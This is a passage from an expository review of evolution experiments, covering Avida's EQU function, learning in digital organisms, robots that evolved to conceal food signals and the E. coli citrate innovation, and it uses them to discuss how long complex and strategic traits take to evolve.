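Lenski and colleagues ran 50 populations, each starting with 3,600 identical copies of the ancestor. Every run lasted 100,000 updates. An update is Avida's unit of time, in which organisms execute 30 instructions each on average. The ancestor needed 189 instructions to reproduce, so a run lasted 15,873 ancestral generations. (The true number of generations varied, because descendants took more or less time to reproduce than the ancestor did.)

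EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations, slightly less than half, so the median time to evolve it was somewhat longer than a run.

In further runs, Lenski and colleagues removed the reward for each of the eight simpler functions in turn, and then for each pair of them, keeping everything else the same. This made 36 environments, with ten populations in each. EQU evolved in at least one population in every environment, and in 124 of the 360 populations overall. That is 34 percent, compared with 46 percent when all the functions earned rewards. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), but removing rewards may still have made EQU somewhat less likely to evolve.

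Another 50 populations received a reward only for EQU. None evolved it, even though they tried more genomes on average (21.5 million per population, compared with 12.2 million in the original environment). The large reward for EQU did not make up for the lack of rewards for intermediate steps.

### The case-study lineage

Lenski and colleagues traced one successful population's line of descent from the ancestor to the most common genome at the end of the run. They counted a step whenever an offspring's genome differed from its parent's. The line had 344 steps, and EQU appeared at step 111, after about 4,360 ancestral generations.

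| Function | Nand operations needed | Reward | First appeared at step | Ancestral generations (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAND | 1 | 2 | 17 | 180 |
| OR_N (A or not B) | 2 | 4 | 20 | 200 |
| NOT | 1 | 2 | 34 | 440 |
| AND | 2 | 4 | 40 | 600 |
| AND_N (A and not B) | 3 | 8 | 42 | 630 |
| NOR (neither A nor B) | 4 | 16 | 56 | 1,200 |
| OR | 3 | 8 | 85 | 2,660 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 | 111 | 4,360 |
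| XOR (A or B but not both) | 4 | 16 | after EQU | after 4,360 |

The functions did not appear strictly in order of difficulty. NOR came before OR, and XOR came after EQU even though it needs one fewer operation. The lineage also lost functions as it gained others. The mutation that produced OR_N at step 20 destroyed NAND, which returned two steps later. Selection favoured the exchange because OR_N was worth twice as much as NAND.

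Of the 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. Most of the harmful ones reduced fitness by less than 3 percent, but two were severe. Step 63 cut fitness by about two thirds, and the next mutation repaired the damage.

The other severe mutation came just before EQU. By step 109, the lineage performed seven of the eight simpler functions. At step 110, a mutation replaced an instruction that does nothing by itself with one that writes a position in the genome into storage. This destroyed NAND and halved the organism's fitness, and only two organisms ever had the resulting genome. About two generations later, a mutation in one of their offspring replaced an input-output instruction with one that stores a number for later use. This destroyed AND but completed EQU. Fitness rose to eight times the parent's and about four times its level at step 109.

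To test whether EQU depended on the harmful mutation or the mutation had simply spread with it, Lenski and colleagues reversed the mutation in the first organism to perform EQU. The organism lost the function, so EQU in that genome depended on a change that had been very harmful when it arose.

They also tested how many instructions EQU needed by replacing each of the organism's 60 instructions, one at a time, with one that did nothing. Thirty-five of the replacements destroyed EQU. Of those 35 instructions, 22 were also necessary for simpler functions, and 27 had arisen by mutation since the ancestor, all but one of them before any organism performed EQU. Most of the instructions EQU needed were therefore in place before the last mutation, many of them because they were already useful for simpler functions.

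EQU depended on 35 instructions, so copying errors could easily break it. At the experiment's error rate, changed instructions alone would destroy it in about 8 percent of copies. But an organism with a fourfold advantage can lose 8 percent of its offspring and still spread rapidly, and EQU lasted until the end of the run.

The other populations took different routes. Across all 23, EQU first appeared after 51 to 721 steps and depended on 17 to 43 instructions, with a median of 28. These instruction counts are minimums, because removing one instruction at a time does not reveal parts that have a backup. The immediate parents of the first EQU performers could already perform four to eight of the simpler functions. In 20 of the 23 cases, the mutation that completed EQU would have been harmful if EQU had earned no reward, usually because it damaged simpler functions.

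### Blocking harmful mutations

Three of the 23 populations needed a harmful mutation immediately before the one that produced EQU. Barton and Zuidema (2003), in the commentary *Evolution*, found this less surprising than it may seem. A mutation that lowers fitness by a fraction s lasts about 1/s generations, and a second mutation must turn the harm into an advantage within that time. A mutation that halves fitness lasts about two generations, which is how long the harmful mutation in the case study had.

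Weissman and colleagues modelled this kind of valley crossing, and its rate depends on the product of the two mutation rates. If both rates are ten times lower, such pairs of mutations are a hundred times rarer. Avida's error rate per instruction was about 250,000 times the error rate per DNA base that Yudkowsky cites. Barton and Zuidema concluded that selection would be unlikely to pick up such pairs in most real organisms.

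The 2003 experiment did not show whether harmful mutations helped in the long run, because populations might have reached EQU just as easily without them. Covert (2010), in *On the Beneficial Effects of Deleterious Mutations*, tested this by running each mutant on a separate simulated processor before it could enter the population. If the mutation was harmful, the software either restored the parent's genome or tried new mutations until it found an acceptable one. For each treatment, Covert ran 50 populations of up to 10,000 organisms for about 45,000 generations.

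Covert tested five versions of the treatment, which differed, for instance, in whether they allowed mutations that reduced fitness by less than 1 percent. In all five, populations typically ended with significantly lower fitness than untreated populations. But under each version, at least one population matched the highest fitness among the untreated ones. Harmful mutations therefore made high fitness easier to reach but were not necessary for it. When Covert blocked both harmful and neutral mutations, populations adapted very little. Blocking only lethal mutations had no significant effect.

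Covert wrote in a later summary that, across the 50 untreated populations, only 36 harmful mutations became helpful in combination with another mutation, and that 11 of these were necessary for further evolution. Covert and three colleagues published the work as *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones* (2013). They reported that a substantially higher or lower mutation rate reduced or eliminated the long-term benefit of harmful mutations, while recombination did not.

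Covert's results strengthen one finding of the 2003 experiment by showing that a process that rejects every harmful change can get stuck. They also limit how far that finding applies, because the advantage of tolerating harmful changes depends on the mutation rate.

### Did the experimenters build the staircase?

The main objection to the 2003 experiment is that the experimenters set up the steps to the complex function themselves, by choosing which functions to reward and doubling the reward with each extra nand operation. William Dembski, a mathematician and proponent of intelligent design, argued that the simulation presupposes what it is supposed to prove. In a passage quoted in *Evolving Complex Stuff* on The Panda's Thumb, he objected that a complex system may contain working subsystems even if not all of its parts are, or ever were, useful. The biologist Francisco Ayala expressed a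 broader doubt, telling O'Neill that "computers can give you only what you put in."

Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection and replied that a complex feature built on simpler, useful functions "is precisely what evolutionary theory requires". This reply is fair if the experiment tests the conditional claim that blind mutation and selection can build a complex trait *if* simpler functions are useful. Behe had defined a system as irreducibly complex if removing any part stops it from working, and argued that such systems could not evolve by Darwinian means. The Panda's Thumb points out that the 35 instructions behind EQU evolved even though they fit this definition.

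The experimenters also specified only the correct outputs, not the programs that should produce them, and the 23 successful populations arrived at 23 different programs. They set no fixed sequence of steps, and none of the eight simpler functions was essential. Each was missing from at least one of the organisms whose offspring first performed EQU, and EQU still evolved in some populations whichever one or two of these functions went unrewarded.

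The control runs are less informative about how many intermediates are needed. They removed the rewards for one, two or all eight of the simpler functions, but tested nothing between two and eight. EQU might evolve nearly as often with four rewarded functions, or hardly ever.

The 50 failures are good evidence that EQU takes more than 265,000 generations on average to appear without rewarded steps, but they do not show how much more, or prove that it cannot evolve that way. The runs add up to about 794,000 ancestral generations. If EQU had the same chance of appearing in every generation, and the average wait were 265,000 generations, there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no success in all 50 runs.

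Winston Ewert later argued that Avida's individual instructions are too simple for EQU to count as irreducibly complex, because chance could assemble a system made of such probable parts. *Once again, desperately dissing Avida* (The Panda's Thumb, 2014) replies that the control runs had already tested whether chance could assemble EQU. None of the roughly 2.5 billion organisms in the populations rewarded only for EQU performed it.

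However, chance can produce most of the simpler functions. Nelson and Sanford (2011), in *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*, ran 20 populations for about 10,000 generations with no rewards. Seven of the nine functions appeared in at least 60 percent of the runs, but XOR and EQU never appeared. This suggests that mutation readily supplies the simpler functions, but selection has to preserve them long enough for mutation to build on them.

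Nelson and Sanford, who doubt that Avida's results carry over to living things, also varied the size of the rewards. By default, even the easiest function doubles an organism's fitness, and advantages that large are extremely rare in nature. When they gave every function the same fitness advantage, none spread to half the population at 7.5 percent or less. At about 20 percent, roughly half the functions spread that far.

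Copying errors may explain part of this threshold. Nelson and Sanford used an error rate of 0.75 percent per instruction, three times the rate in the 2003 experiment. At that rate, a function that depended on ten instructions would break in about 7 percent of copies, enough to cancel a 7.5 percent advantage. The threshold therefore shows that rewarded steps help little if the reward is too small to offset copying errors, but it is not a general limit on selection.

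*Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment without the rising scale of rewards. The organisms could perform NOT from the start, and a hard function earned no more than an easy one. Half the populations also had parasites, which were self-copying programs like their hosts. A parasite could infect a host only if both performed the same function. It then took 80 percent of the host's processor time. EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without them.

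The parasites made hard functions valuable to hosts because few parasites could perform them. Individual parasites often performed four or five functions, so a host could not escape by returning to a function its ancestors had abandoned. In a separate treatment, Zaman and colleagues copied a mix of parasites from the halfway point of the original runs, prevented them from evolving further, and exposed hosts to them. These hosts became more complex than hosts without parasites, but less complex than hosts whose parasites evolved with them.

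This experiment shows that competition between organisms can create an incentive similar to rising rewards, which answers that part of the objection. It does not answer Dembski's point about useful subsystems, because Zaman and colleagues still chose the nine functions and the rule for infection, and a host could survive by performing any one of those functions.

Whether a particular trait in nature or in an AI system has useful intermediate steps is a question that Avida cannot settle.

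### Why EQU is not goal-directed

EQU is a complex trait because it works only when many heritable instructions are present together. It is not goal-directed, because the organism does not adjust its behaviour to reach an end. Like a pocket calculator, the hand-written program gives different outputs for different inputs, but it runs the same 19 instructions every time.

An evolved program can be less regular, since Avida's instructions include tests and jumps. But none of the 26 instructions checks whether an output earned a reward. So unlike a thermostat, which senses the effect of its own heating, an organism cannot detect a wrong answer and try another.

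If an experimenter stopped rewarding EQU and began rewarding XOR, which gives exactly the opposite output, an organism that performed only EQU would go on performing it until a neighbour's offspring replaced it. The population might switch to XOR over many generations, because mutants that performed XOR would leave more copies, but no organism would have changed its behaviour to earn the reward.

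The hosts that escaped parasites by performing EQU did not detect the parasites or choose a function to avoid them. The trait was therefore not strategic, even though its value depended on what other organisms did.

The time EQU took to evolve is therefore a poor estimate of how long a goal-directed trait would take. Such a trait also needs a way to sense the result of an action and correct the next one, which might take many more generations to evolve. The trait might evolve in fewer generations if the organisms start with instructions for sensing and moving, as they did in later experiments on navigation.

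## How simple goal-directed behaviour evolved in programs and robots

Researchers later added instructions for moving, turning and sensing to Avida. Unlike the organisms that computed EQU, programs could then act, sense the result and act again. Some populations evolved programs that follow a trail, return to it after a wrong turn and, more rarely, learn from the mistake. In separate experiments, simulated robots evolved to signal to one another and to conceal where food was.

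### Following a path and counting steps

To study how memory evolves, Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2013), in *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution*, gave each organism its own grid with one of four paths of food squares. Two paths had only right turns and two had only left turns. The ancestor could only copy itself. An organism that sensed its square received a number: 0 on a straight stretch, 2 at a right turn, 4 at a left turn and −1 off the path. Each new path square an organism reached doubled its reward, unless a step off the path cancelled the gain.

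In one of the 50 populations, organisms evolved the ability to count their steps, which nobody had selected for directly. On left-turn paths they walked one square past the end, which is how an organism normally detects that a path has ended. On right-turn paths they turned back after a fixed distance, without leaving the path.

The organism counted its steps with a loop of 16 instructions. On each pass, it turned right, sensed the number on its square and skipped that many instructions. On a straight stretch it skipped none, and the next instruction turned it back to the left. At a right turn it skipped that left turn and so followed the path. In both cases it then took a step and added one to a running total. The loop ended when the total reached 128, which the organism got by reading the position of an instruction in its own genome.

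The lineage began to move within seven generations, when a single mutation nearly doubled its fitness. The counting loop took far longer to evolve. One part was complete by about generation 360 but brought no immediate benefit. Another began around generation 1,570 with three simultaneous mutations that lowered fitness by about 3 percent. The loop reached its final form after about 8,700 generations, but the organism still could not follow right-turn paths. At about generation 9,625, a mutation inserted an instruction ahead of the loop, which shifted the instruction that set the loop's limit into position 128. This happened to suit the right-turn paths, which ran for 127 steps after their third turn.

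The organism's behaviour was goal-directed only within a narrow range of conditions. Grabowski and colleagues then tried it on new paths. It followed a lengthened left-turn path but turned back too early on a lengthened right-turn path. On an unfamiliar left-turn path, it took the first turn the wrong way and stopped. On an unfamiliar right-turn path, it reached the end but never finished reproducing.

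### Correcting mistakes and learning from them

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Associative Learning* (2020), Pontes, Mobley and colleagues made the task harder by assigning new random numbers to right and left turns at every birth. The numbers for straight stretches and empty squares stayed the same. An organism could therefore inherit a rule for going straight, but it had to learn during its life which number meant which turn.

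The ancestor could not move or sense its surroundings. Its genome held one working instruction, which made it reproduce, and a row of blanks. An organism gained a point for each new food square and lost one for each step off the trail. A higher score made its offspring's programs run faster, but the organism could not sense its own score.

Populations evolved two main solutions. Organisms that used error recovery always tried the same direction first at a turn, and if they landed on an empty square, they stepped back and took the other direction. They never learned, so they repeated the mistake at every turn in the other direction, and they typically scored about 80 percent of the maximum. Organisms that used associative learning linked a number to a direction early in life and then turned correctly for the rest of the trail. The best of these scored 97 to 99 percent.

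In three of the four environments, the trail began with the same pattern in every generation. In one, for example, the first turn was always to the right. In 54 of the 150 populations that evolved in these environments, the most common organism at the end of evolution completed the trail. Of these organisms, 42 used error recovery, 11 used learning and one used a mixture. In the fourth environment the first two turns were unpredictable, and none of its 50 populations produced an organism that got past the first turn. Learning would have helped there too, but simple reflexes, such as always turning right first, brought no reliable reward, so selection could not accumulate the parts that learning needs.

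Pontes and colleagues traced 21 lineages that had evolved learning, and all of them had evolved movement first, then sensing, then navigation by reflex, and then learning. Wherever organisms learned by stepping off the trail, their ancestors had already evolved the ability to recover from errors.

On unfamiliar trails, the organisms that only corrected their mistakes did better than most of the learners, and finished every trail the researchers tried. Most learners depended on the starting pattern of the trails they had evolved on, and only 2 of the 11 populations produced learners that could handle every trail. Even these learners could not replace an association once they had formed it, so they fell back on correcting their mistakes when the researchers swapped the signs partway along.

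To see whether more flexible learning could evolve, Pontes and colleagues ran 900 more populations in which the signs swapped near the end of every trail. Eighteen evolved some ability to relearn. In ten of these, the organisms could cope with any number of swaps, although their ancestors had experienced only one per lifetime.

Learning may have been rare partly because error recovery already worked well. Learning also needed parts that were useless on their own. In one lineage, the machinery for storing a sign in memory had been in the genome for many generations without affecting performance. A single mutation then connected it to error recovery, and the score rose from 81 to 98 percent in one generation.

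In *Potentiating Mutations Facilitate the Evolution of Associative Learning in Digital Organisms*, Ferguson and Ofria (2023) simplified the task by replacing the grid with a sequence of states. The organism had to choose the right move in each state. They classified an organism as a learner or an error corrector only if it behaved that way in each of 100 trials with fresh signs. After about 3,600 generations, 16 of 200 populations had evolved learning and 140 had evolved error correction.

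Error correction evolved in 70 percent of populations, whereas EQU evolved in 46 percent over more than four times as many generations. Unlike EQU, error correction requires sensing and correction, but its evolutionary path was smoother because each additional correct move raised fitness by 25 percent. With that advantage, a type takes only about 41 generations to grow from 1 to 99 percent of a well-mixed population. The mutation rate per copied instruction was also three times that in the EQU experiment.

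Ferguson and Ofria also restarted evolution from successive ancestors of four successful populations, about 50 times from each ancestor. Populations started from the original ancestor had an 8 percent chance of evolving learning. In one lineage, a mutation with no effect on fitness raised the chance to 92 percent, and learning appeared 53 genetic steps later. In another, the mutation that helped most was harmful when it arose. The four lineages were among the shortest that led to learning, so they may be unusual, but they show that a population can become likely to evolve a new ability before its members' behaviour shows any sign of it.

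### Robots that mislead one another

Navigation involves no other agents, so the best evidence on strategic traits comes from robots that compete for food. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) simulated colonies of ten robots in an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both sources gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. Every twentieth of a second, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost a point if it was at the poison. It could also switch on a blue light that other robots could see, but it earned no points for signalling.

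A small network with 30 inherited weights controlled each robot, using ten sensor readings to steer it and switch its light on or off. The weights were random at first. In every generation, the researchers bred from either the best 20 percent of the 1,000 robots or the robots in the best 20 percent of the 100 colonies. They ran each version of the experiment 20 times, for 500 generations each time. They placed the robots at random at the start of each trial, so a fixed route would not have led to the food. Evolved controllers behaved the same way when the team installed them in physical robots.

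When colonies consisted of identical robots and the best colonies reproduced, signalling helped everyone. Robots evolved to light up mainly near the food in 12 runs and mainly near the poison in the other eight. Floreano and colleagues tested how the robots responded to light by placing each one half a metre from a stationary, lit robot. The robots approached the light in all 12 runs where it marked food, and avoided it in seven of the eight where it marked poison.

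*Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics*, a review, explains that signalling systems are hard to evolve because a signal and the response to it may each be useless or harmful without the other. Crowding can solve this problem. If robots flash blue light at random but gather at the food, the food becomes the brightest place in the arena, so approaching blue light helps robots find food before any robot has evolved to signal.

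When colonies instead consisted of unrelated robots and the best individuals reproduced, robots in all 20 runs tended to light up far from the food, yet in 17 of those runs they were still attracted to blue light. Floreano and colleagues call this deceptive signalling, and it made the colonies worse at foraging than colonies whose lights the researchers had disabled.

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, followed a similar conflict generation by generation. To measure how much the blue light revealed, they divided each robot's view into quarters, ranked these from brightest to dimmest, and recorded how often the food lay in each. The information in the light is

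I = (ln 4 − H) / ln 4, where H = −Σ p_q ln p_q.

Here p_q is the share of time the food was in the quarter with rank q. The measure is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any quarter and 1 if it is always in a quarter of the same rank.

Information peaked at about 0.12 in generation 16. If the other three quarters were equally likely, the food would then have been in the brightest quarter about 52 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. But attracting rivals made it harder to feed, because only eight robots could feed at once and they pushed each other away. Selection therefore favoured robots that stayed dark at the food. From about generation 52, robots were clearly less likely to light up near the food than near the poison. By the end of the experiment, 61.5 percent of robots never lit up near the food, though 11.2 percent still did so more than half the time.

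The robots never evolved to conceal the food completely. As the light became less informative, robots were less attracted to it, so a robot that lit up at the food lost less. Mitri and colleagues argue that this weakening selection left a stable mixture of concealing and revealing robots.

Keeping its light off near food is a simple strategic trait. The robot changes its behaviour according to where it is, and benefits because other robots go elsewhere. It does not have to predict what its rivals will do or check whether it has fooled them. This trait evolved in about 50 generations, so not every strategic trait needs thousands, though Boudry's figure concerns drives, which these robots lack.

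Selection also had standing variation to work with. The first weights were random, so about half of the original robots would have had a negative link between the food sensor and the light, which tends to switch the light off at the food. Selection combined and strengthened such tendencies, which were present from the start.

### Parasites and cheats in Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray started Tierra with a self-copying program he had written by hand. He set no task, and selection favoured only fast replication. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2013) describes how genomes became shorter, since a short program takes less time to copy. Some programs then began to run other programs' copying code, which let them shrink further. Ray called these programs parasites, while Fortuna and colleagues call them cheaters. Ray also reported that some hosts resisted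 parasites and that, later, other programs exploited those that replicated cooperatively.

A Tierra parasite is simpler than its ancestor, like the self-copying machine that loses its brake. It also depends on a rule Ray built in, which let programs run but not overwrite code in one another's memory. Such a parasite does not need to respond to what its host does, so it is not strategic in the sense that the robots were.

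### What the experimenters supplied

All the Avida and Tierra experiments began with a working self-copier. This was a large head start, because most regions of the space of possible genomes contain nothing that can replicate, as Canino-Koning, Wiser and Ofria (2019) point out in *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration*. None of the generation counts includes the search for a first self-copier, since there are no generations until something reproduces. Pontes and colleagues gave their organisms an even larger head start by letting them reproduce with a single instruction.

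Ready-made instructions for moving and sensing also saved time, whereas an animal needs muscles or something similar before it can move at all. Grabowski and colleagues used an ancestor with 100 instructions, a copying error rate of 0.75 percent and a population of 3,600. If there were 30 kinds of instruction, about 90 offspring in each generation would acquire a new "move" instruction. If moving had required three particular instructions in a row, an offspring that gained all three at once would appear about once in 180,000 generations, though the wait would be shorter if harmless partial versions persisted.

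Studies of predators in Avida gave organisms the same help. *From Cues to Signals*, which examines how prey evolve mimicry, gave organisms an "attack" instruction that let them consume others. A mutation could therefore produce a predator without the means of attack having to evolve.

Pontes and colleagues tested how much some of these built-in advantages mattered by removing them. Without the instruction for stepping backwards, many organisms still completed the trail because they had evolved an equivalent from other instructions. Cutting the available memory from 26 numbers to two made no significant difference to how often relearning evolved. Making the start of the trail unpredictable had by far the largest effect, eliminating both learning and error recovery. The reward for simple first steps mattered more than the backward-step instruction or the extra memory.

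The robots' search space was much smaller. Their controllers had thirty weights of 8 bits each, or 240 bits in total, which gives about 10⁷² possible controllers, far too many to try at random. But breeding from one robot in five can add about 2.3 bits per generation, even under the older, stricter limit on how much information selection can add. At that rate, selection could specify all 240 bits in about 103 generations. The researchers had also fixed the network's layout, so changing one or a few weights was enough to alter when the light came on. Pontes and colleagues note that neural networks are by design suited to forming associations, so learning takes fewer mutations to evolve in them than in Avida.

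Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, describes an even smaller search. To study how backbones evolved, researchers built swimming robots whose genomes specified only the stiffness and length of the tail. They ran the experiment for ten generations of three robots each.

### Comparing the figures

The table shows how long each trait had to evolve and how often it did so. (It leaves out Tierra, where there was no target trait by which to count successes.)

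| Trait | Starting point | Generations | Runs that succeeded | Test under changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step counting (Grabowski and colleagues) | Self-copier | About 9,600 to follow both kinds of path | 1 of 50 | Failed on unfamiliar paths |
| Error recovery (Pontes and colleagues) | One "reproduce" instruction | Not stated | 42 of 150 | Finished every new trail tried |
| Learning (Pontes and colleagues) | One "reproduce" instruction | Not stated | 11 of 150 | Two of the 11 handled any trail |
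| Relearning (Pontes and colleagues) | One "reproduce" instruction | Not stated | 18 of 900 | Ten of the 18 handled repeated swaps |
| Error correction, simplified task (Ferguson and Ofria) | Able only to reproduce | Up to 3,600 | 140 of 200 | Consistent in 100 trials with fresh signs |
| Learning, simplified task (Ferguson and Ofria) | Able only to reproduce | Up to 3,600 | 16 of 200 | Consistent in 100 trials with fresh signs |
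| Signalling with a matching response (Floreano and colleagues) | Random 30-weight network | Up to 500 | 19 of 20 | Approached or avoided another robot's light |
| Deceptive signalling (Floreano and colleagues) | Random 30-weight network | Up to 500 | 20 of 20 | Lit up far from food after random placement |
| Staying dark at food (Mitri and colleagues) | Random 33-weight network | About 50 | Average of 20 runs | Lit up less at food than at poison |

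Extrapolating from these figures to long-range planning would be a mistake. The two strategic traits took fewer generations than step counting, although deception is usually considered more sophisticated. The ordering reflects how much the experimenters had supplied and how many changes were still needed to produce each trait. Deception in the robots required suitable values for a few weights, whereas step counting required a loop built from separate instructions.

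Planning would also need abilities that none of these organisms had. A planner must represent what its actions would lead to, compare several sequences of actions, and remember its goal while carrying one out. The learners in Avida stored a sign and reacted to the square they were on. The robots' only memory of touching food or poison was a sensor value that decayed by 5 percent every twentieth of a second, leaving about a third after one second.

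The rewards were also unusually helpful because a trail rewards every correct step, so an organism that follows it for three squares leaves more offspring than one that follows it for two. A plan may bring no reward until its last step succeeds, and an ability to plan may bring none if it lacks one component. Similarly, EQU never evolved in the Avida runs that rewarded only EQU.

*The Evolutionary Origins of Cognition* (Pontes, 2021) reports that attempts to evolve more complex forms of learning in digital organisms, still far simpler than planning, required exponentially growing computing resources. Pontes describes this "complexity barrier" as a recurrent problem in the field, attributes it to the available methods, including how they represent genomes, and argues that natural evolution does not face the same limits. The barrier is therefore a reason to expect longer searches in software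 like Avida, but it does not show how many generations planning would need to evolve elsewhere.

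## What bacteria and yeast evolved over thousands of generations

Digital organisms and simulated robots can evolve only with the parts their programmers provide. Living cells start with thousands of genes from a very long evolutionary history, and no experimenter knows everything those genes can do. Long experiments with the bacterium *E. coli* and with baker's yeast therefore show how selection builds on what a cell has inherited. They also show that a count of generations can be misleading, since one population of bacteria took more than 30,000 generations to gain an ability that other researchers later obtained in a few dozen.

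### Twelve flasks since 1988

Richard Lenski, who also led the 2003 study of EQU, started the long-term evolution experiment (LTEE) in February 1988 with 12 populations of a single strain of *E. coli*. According to Michigan State University's *Evolution in Action*, researchers move 1 percent of each population to a fresh flask of glucose medium every day, and the cells double nearly seven times before the next transfer. The researchers also freeze samples every 500 generations. The cells survive freezing, so researchers can thaw an ancestor and compete it against its descendants, or let it evolve again.

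LTEE's *Return of the coli* (2025) reports that the team restarted the populations at 82,000 generations on 10 September 2025, after moving them from Texas back to Michigan, and later froze samples at 82,500. If nobody has missed a transfer since, the count will have reached about 85,000 by early December 2026. Barrick Lab's *80,000 Generations* notes that the population that evolved to use citrate is 2,500 generations behind most of the others because of past contamination.

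Researchers measure fitness by growing two strains in the same flask and comparing how fast each multiplies. Lenski's team reported in 1991 that average fitness had risen by roughly a third in the first 2,000 generations. Between generations 40,000 and 50,000 it rose by only 3 percent, according to The Scientist's *Ever Evolving E. coli*, so the gain per generation was about 50 times smaller than at the start.

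Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013), in *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations*, found that a power law fits this history well:

fitness = (1 + bt)ᵃ

Here t is the number of generations, the ancestor's fitness is 1, and a and b are positive constants estimated from the data. Because a is well below 1, each further gain takes longer than the last, but the curve has no upper limit. *A Long Way Left Up Darwin’s Mountain* (Zimmer, 2013) reports the team's projection that a cell's division time would fall from 55 minutes to 23 after 2.5 billion generations. The projection spans 50,000 times as many generations as the data, so it mainly illustrates how slowly the curve flattens.

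The gains slowed because the mutations that help most tend to spread first, and a mutation usually helps less in a cell that is already well adapted. Most of the gains came from growing better on glucose, which the ancestors could already use. One population also evolved an ability that its ancestors lacked.

### A food the bacteria could not use

The flasks contain about 12 citrate molecules for every glucose molecule. In *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) trace this to a recipe from 1950. A little citrate helps *E. coli* absorb iron, but the recipe's inventors added far more because it improved a method for isolating mutants with penicillin. Later laboratories kept the recipe for other purposes. Citrate could also serve as food, but *E. coli* normally cannot take it in when oxygen is present, a trait microbiologists use to tell the species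 from its relatives.

For more than 30,000 generations, no population grew on the citrate. By generation 31,500, a few cells in one population could do so weakly. By generation 33,000, their descendants used it efficiently and dominated the flask, and the population had grown several-fold. None of the other 11 populations had evolved the ability by generation 70,000, according to Blount, Maddamsetti and colleagues, in *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* (2020). That is one success in about 800,000 generations, summed across all 12 populations.

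Citrate use may have taken so long to evolve because it requires one extremely rare mutation. If so, the ancestor should have been as likely to acquire it as any later strain. Alternatively, earlier mutations may have made it easier to evolve, in which case later strains should acquire it more often.

### Replaying evolution from frozen ancestors

Zachary Blount, then Lenski's graduate student, tested these explanations by thawing 270 clones (strains grown from single cells) from different points in the population's history and letting them evolve again. *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (Blount, Barrick and colleagues, 2012) reports that the replays produced 17 citrate-using mutants. They came from 13 clones, all from generation 20,000 or later. Blount, Borland and Lenski's original 2008 paper found none among 8.4 trillion cells of the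 ancestor or 9 trillion cells descended from clones of the first 15,000 generations.

The replays therefore favour the second explanation, though citrate use remained rare even in late clones. They also suggest that the preparation took more than one step. By generation 20,000, the population had split into three coexisting lineages. In the lineage that later evolved citrate use, 8 of the 37 clones tested produced citrate users, compared with 4 of 152 in the other two lineages combined. Blount and colleagues infer that at least one preparatory mutation arose before the split, since all three lineages could produce citrate users, and that at least one more arose afterwards, since one lineage produced them much more often.

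### Preparation, first appearance and refinement

Blount and colleagues divide the evolution of citrate use into three stages. In potentiation, mutations make the trait easier to evolve without producing it. In actualization, the trait first appears, and in refinement it becomes effective.

The first appearance of citrate use is the easiest stage to explain. *E. coli* normally switches on *citT*, the gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, only when oxygen is absent. In 2012 Blount and colleagues found that every citrate user they sequenced had at least one extra copy of a 2,933-letter stretch of DNA that includes *citT*. The duplication had placed one copy of the gene next to a promoter (a stretch of DNA that switches on a neighbouring gene) that works in oxygen.

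Two tests confirmed that the duplication was responsible. When Blount and colleagues inserted the promoter in front of *citT* in a prepared strain, the strain began to grow weakly on citrate. They also isolated 13 descendants of a citrate user that could no longer use citrate themselves, and all 13 had lost the duplication.

The ability to grow on citrate was barely useful at first. After running out of glucose, the engineered strain took more than 60 hours to start growing on citrate, but in the LTEE the next transfer comes within a day. The strain still had a 1 percent fitness advantage over the same strain without the inserted promoter.

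Later mutations made the ability to use citrate far more valuable. Some descendants acquired more copies of the new arrangement, as many as nine in one strain. Another important mutation switched on *dctA*, a gene for a second transporter. For each citrate molecule it brings in, the *citT* protein exports another food molecule, such as succinate, which the *dctA* protein recovers. According to the abstract of a 2014 paper listed on the LTEE website, strains with only the *citT* and *dctA* mutations can use citrate fully.

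That finding changed the question about preparation. If two mutations were enough for the finished trait, the earlier ones must have mattered in some other way, perhaps by helping the weak version survive until the second mutation arrived. Leon and colleagues tested this by inserting an active *citT* gene into the ancestor and into strains from many points in the population's history. Their estimates for the line that led to citrate use were:

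| Strains | Effect of active *citT* on fitness | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor and early strains | +1.7 percent | 0.0 to +3.3 |
| Generations 10,000 to 20,000 | −5.4 percent | −7.2 to −3.6 |
| Generations 25,000 to 27,000 | +0.4 percent | −1.3 to +2.0 |
| Generation 29,000 onwards | +2.4 percent | +1.4 to +3.4 |

The first step was therefore probably slightly useful at the beginning. Leon and colleagues argue that it failed to spread at that point because mutations that improved growth on glucose were more common and gave larger advantages, so their carriers outcompeted any early citrate users. Some of the mutations that did spread made active *citT* harmful. By generation 29,000, later mutations had removed this harm. Most of the large improvements on glucose had also spread by then, so an advantage of 2.4 percent was among the best still available.

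The bacteria acquired the preparatory mutations for reasons unrelated to their later usefulness with citrate. Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues, in *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* (2015), studied one of these mutations, in *gltA*, a gene for an enzyme that helps cells use acetate, a waste product of growth on glucose. The mutation improved growth on acetate. It also happened to let the bacteria tolerate active *citT*. When researchers reversed the mutation in the earliest known citrate user, the duplication that activated *citT* became very harmful. Once the bacteria used citrate efficiently, the same *gltA* mutation slowed their growth, and further mutations then reduced the enzyme's activity to below its original level.

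This history combines several difficulties that waiting-time theory treats separately. The first step toward citrate use was slightly beneficial at first, then harmful, and later beneficial again, because mutations selected for other reasons changed its effect on fitness. A researcher who tested only a strain from generation 15,000 might have concluded that its descendants could not evolve to use citrate.

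### The same ability within weeks

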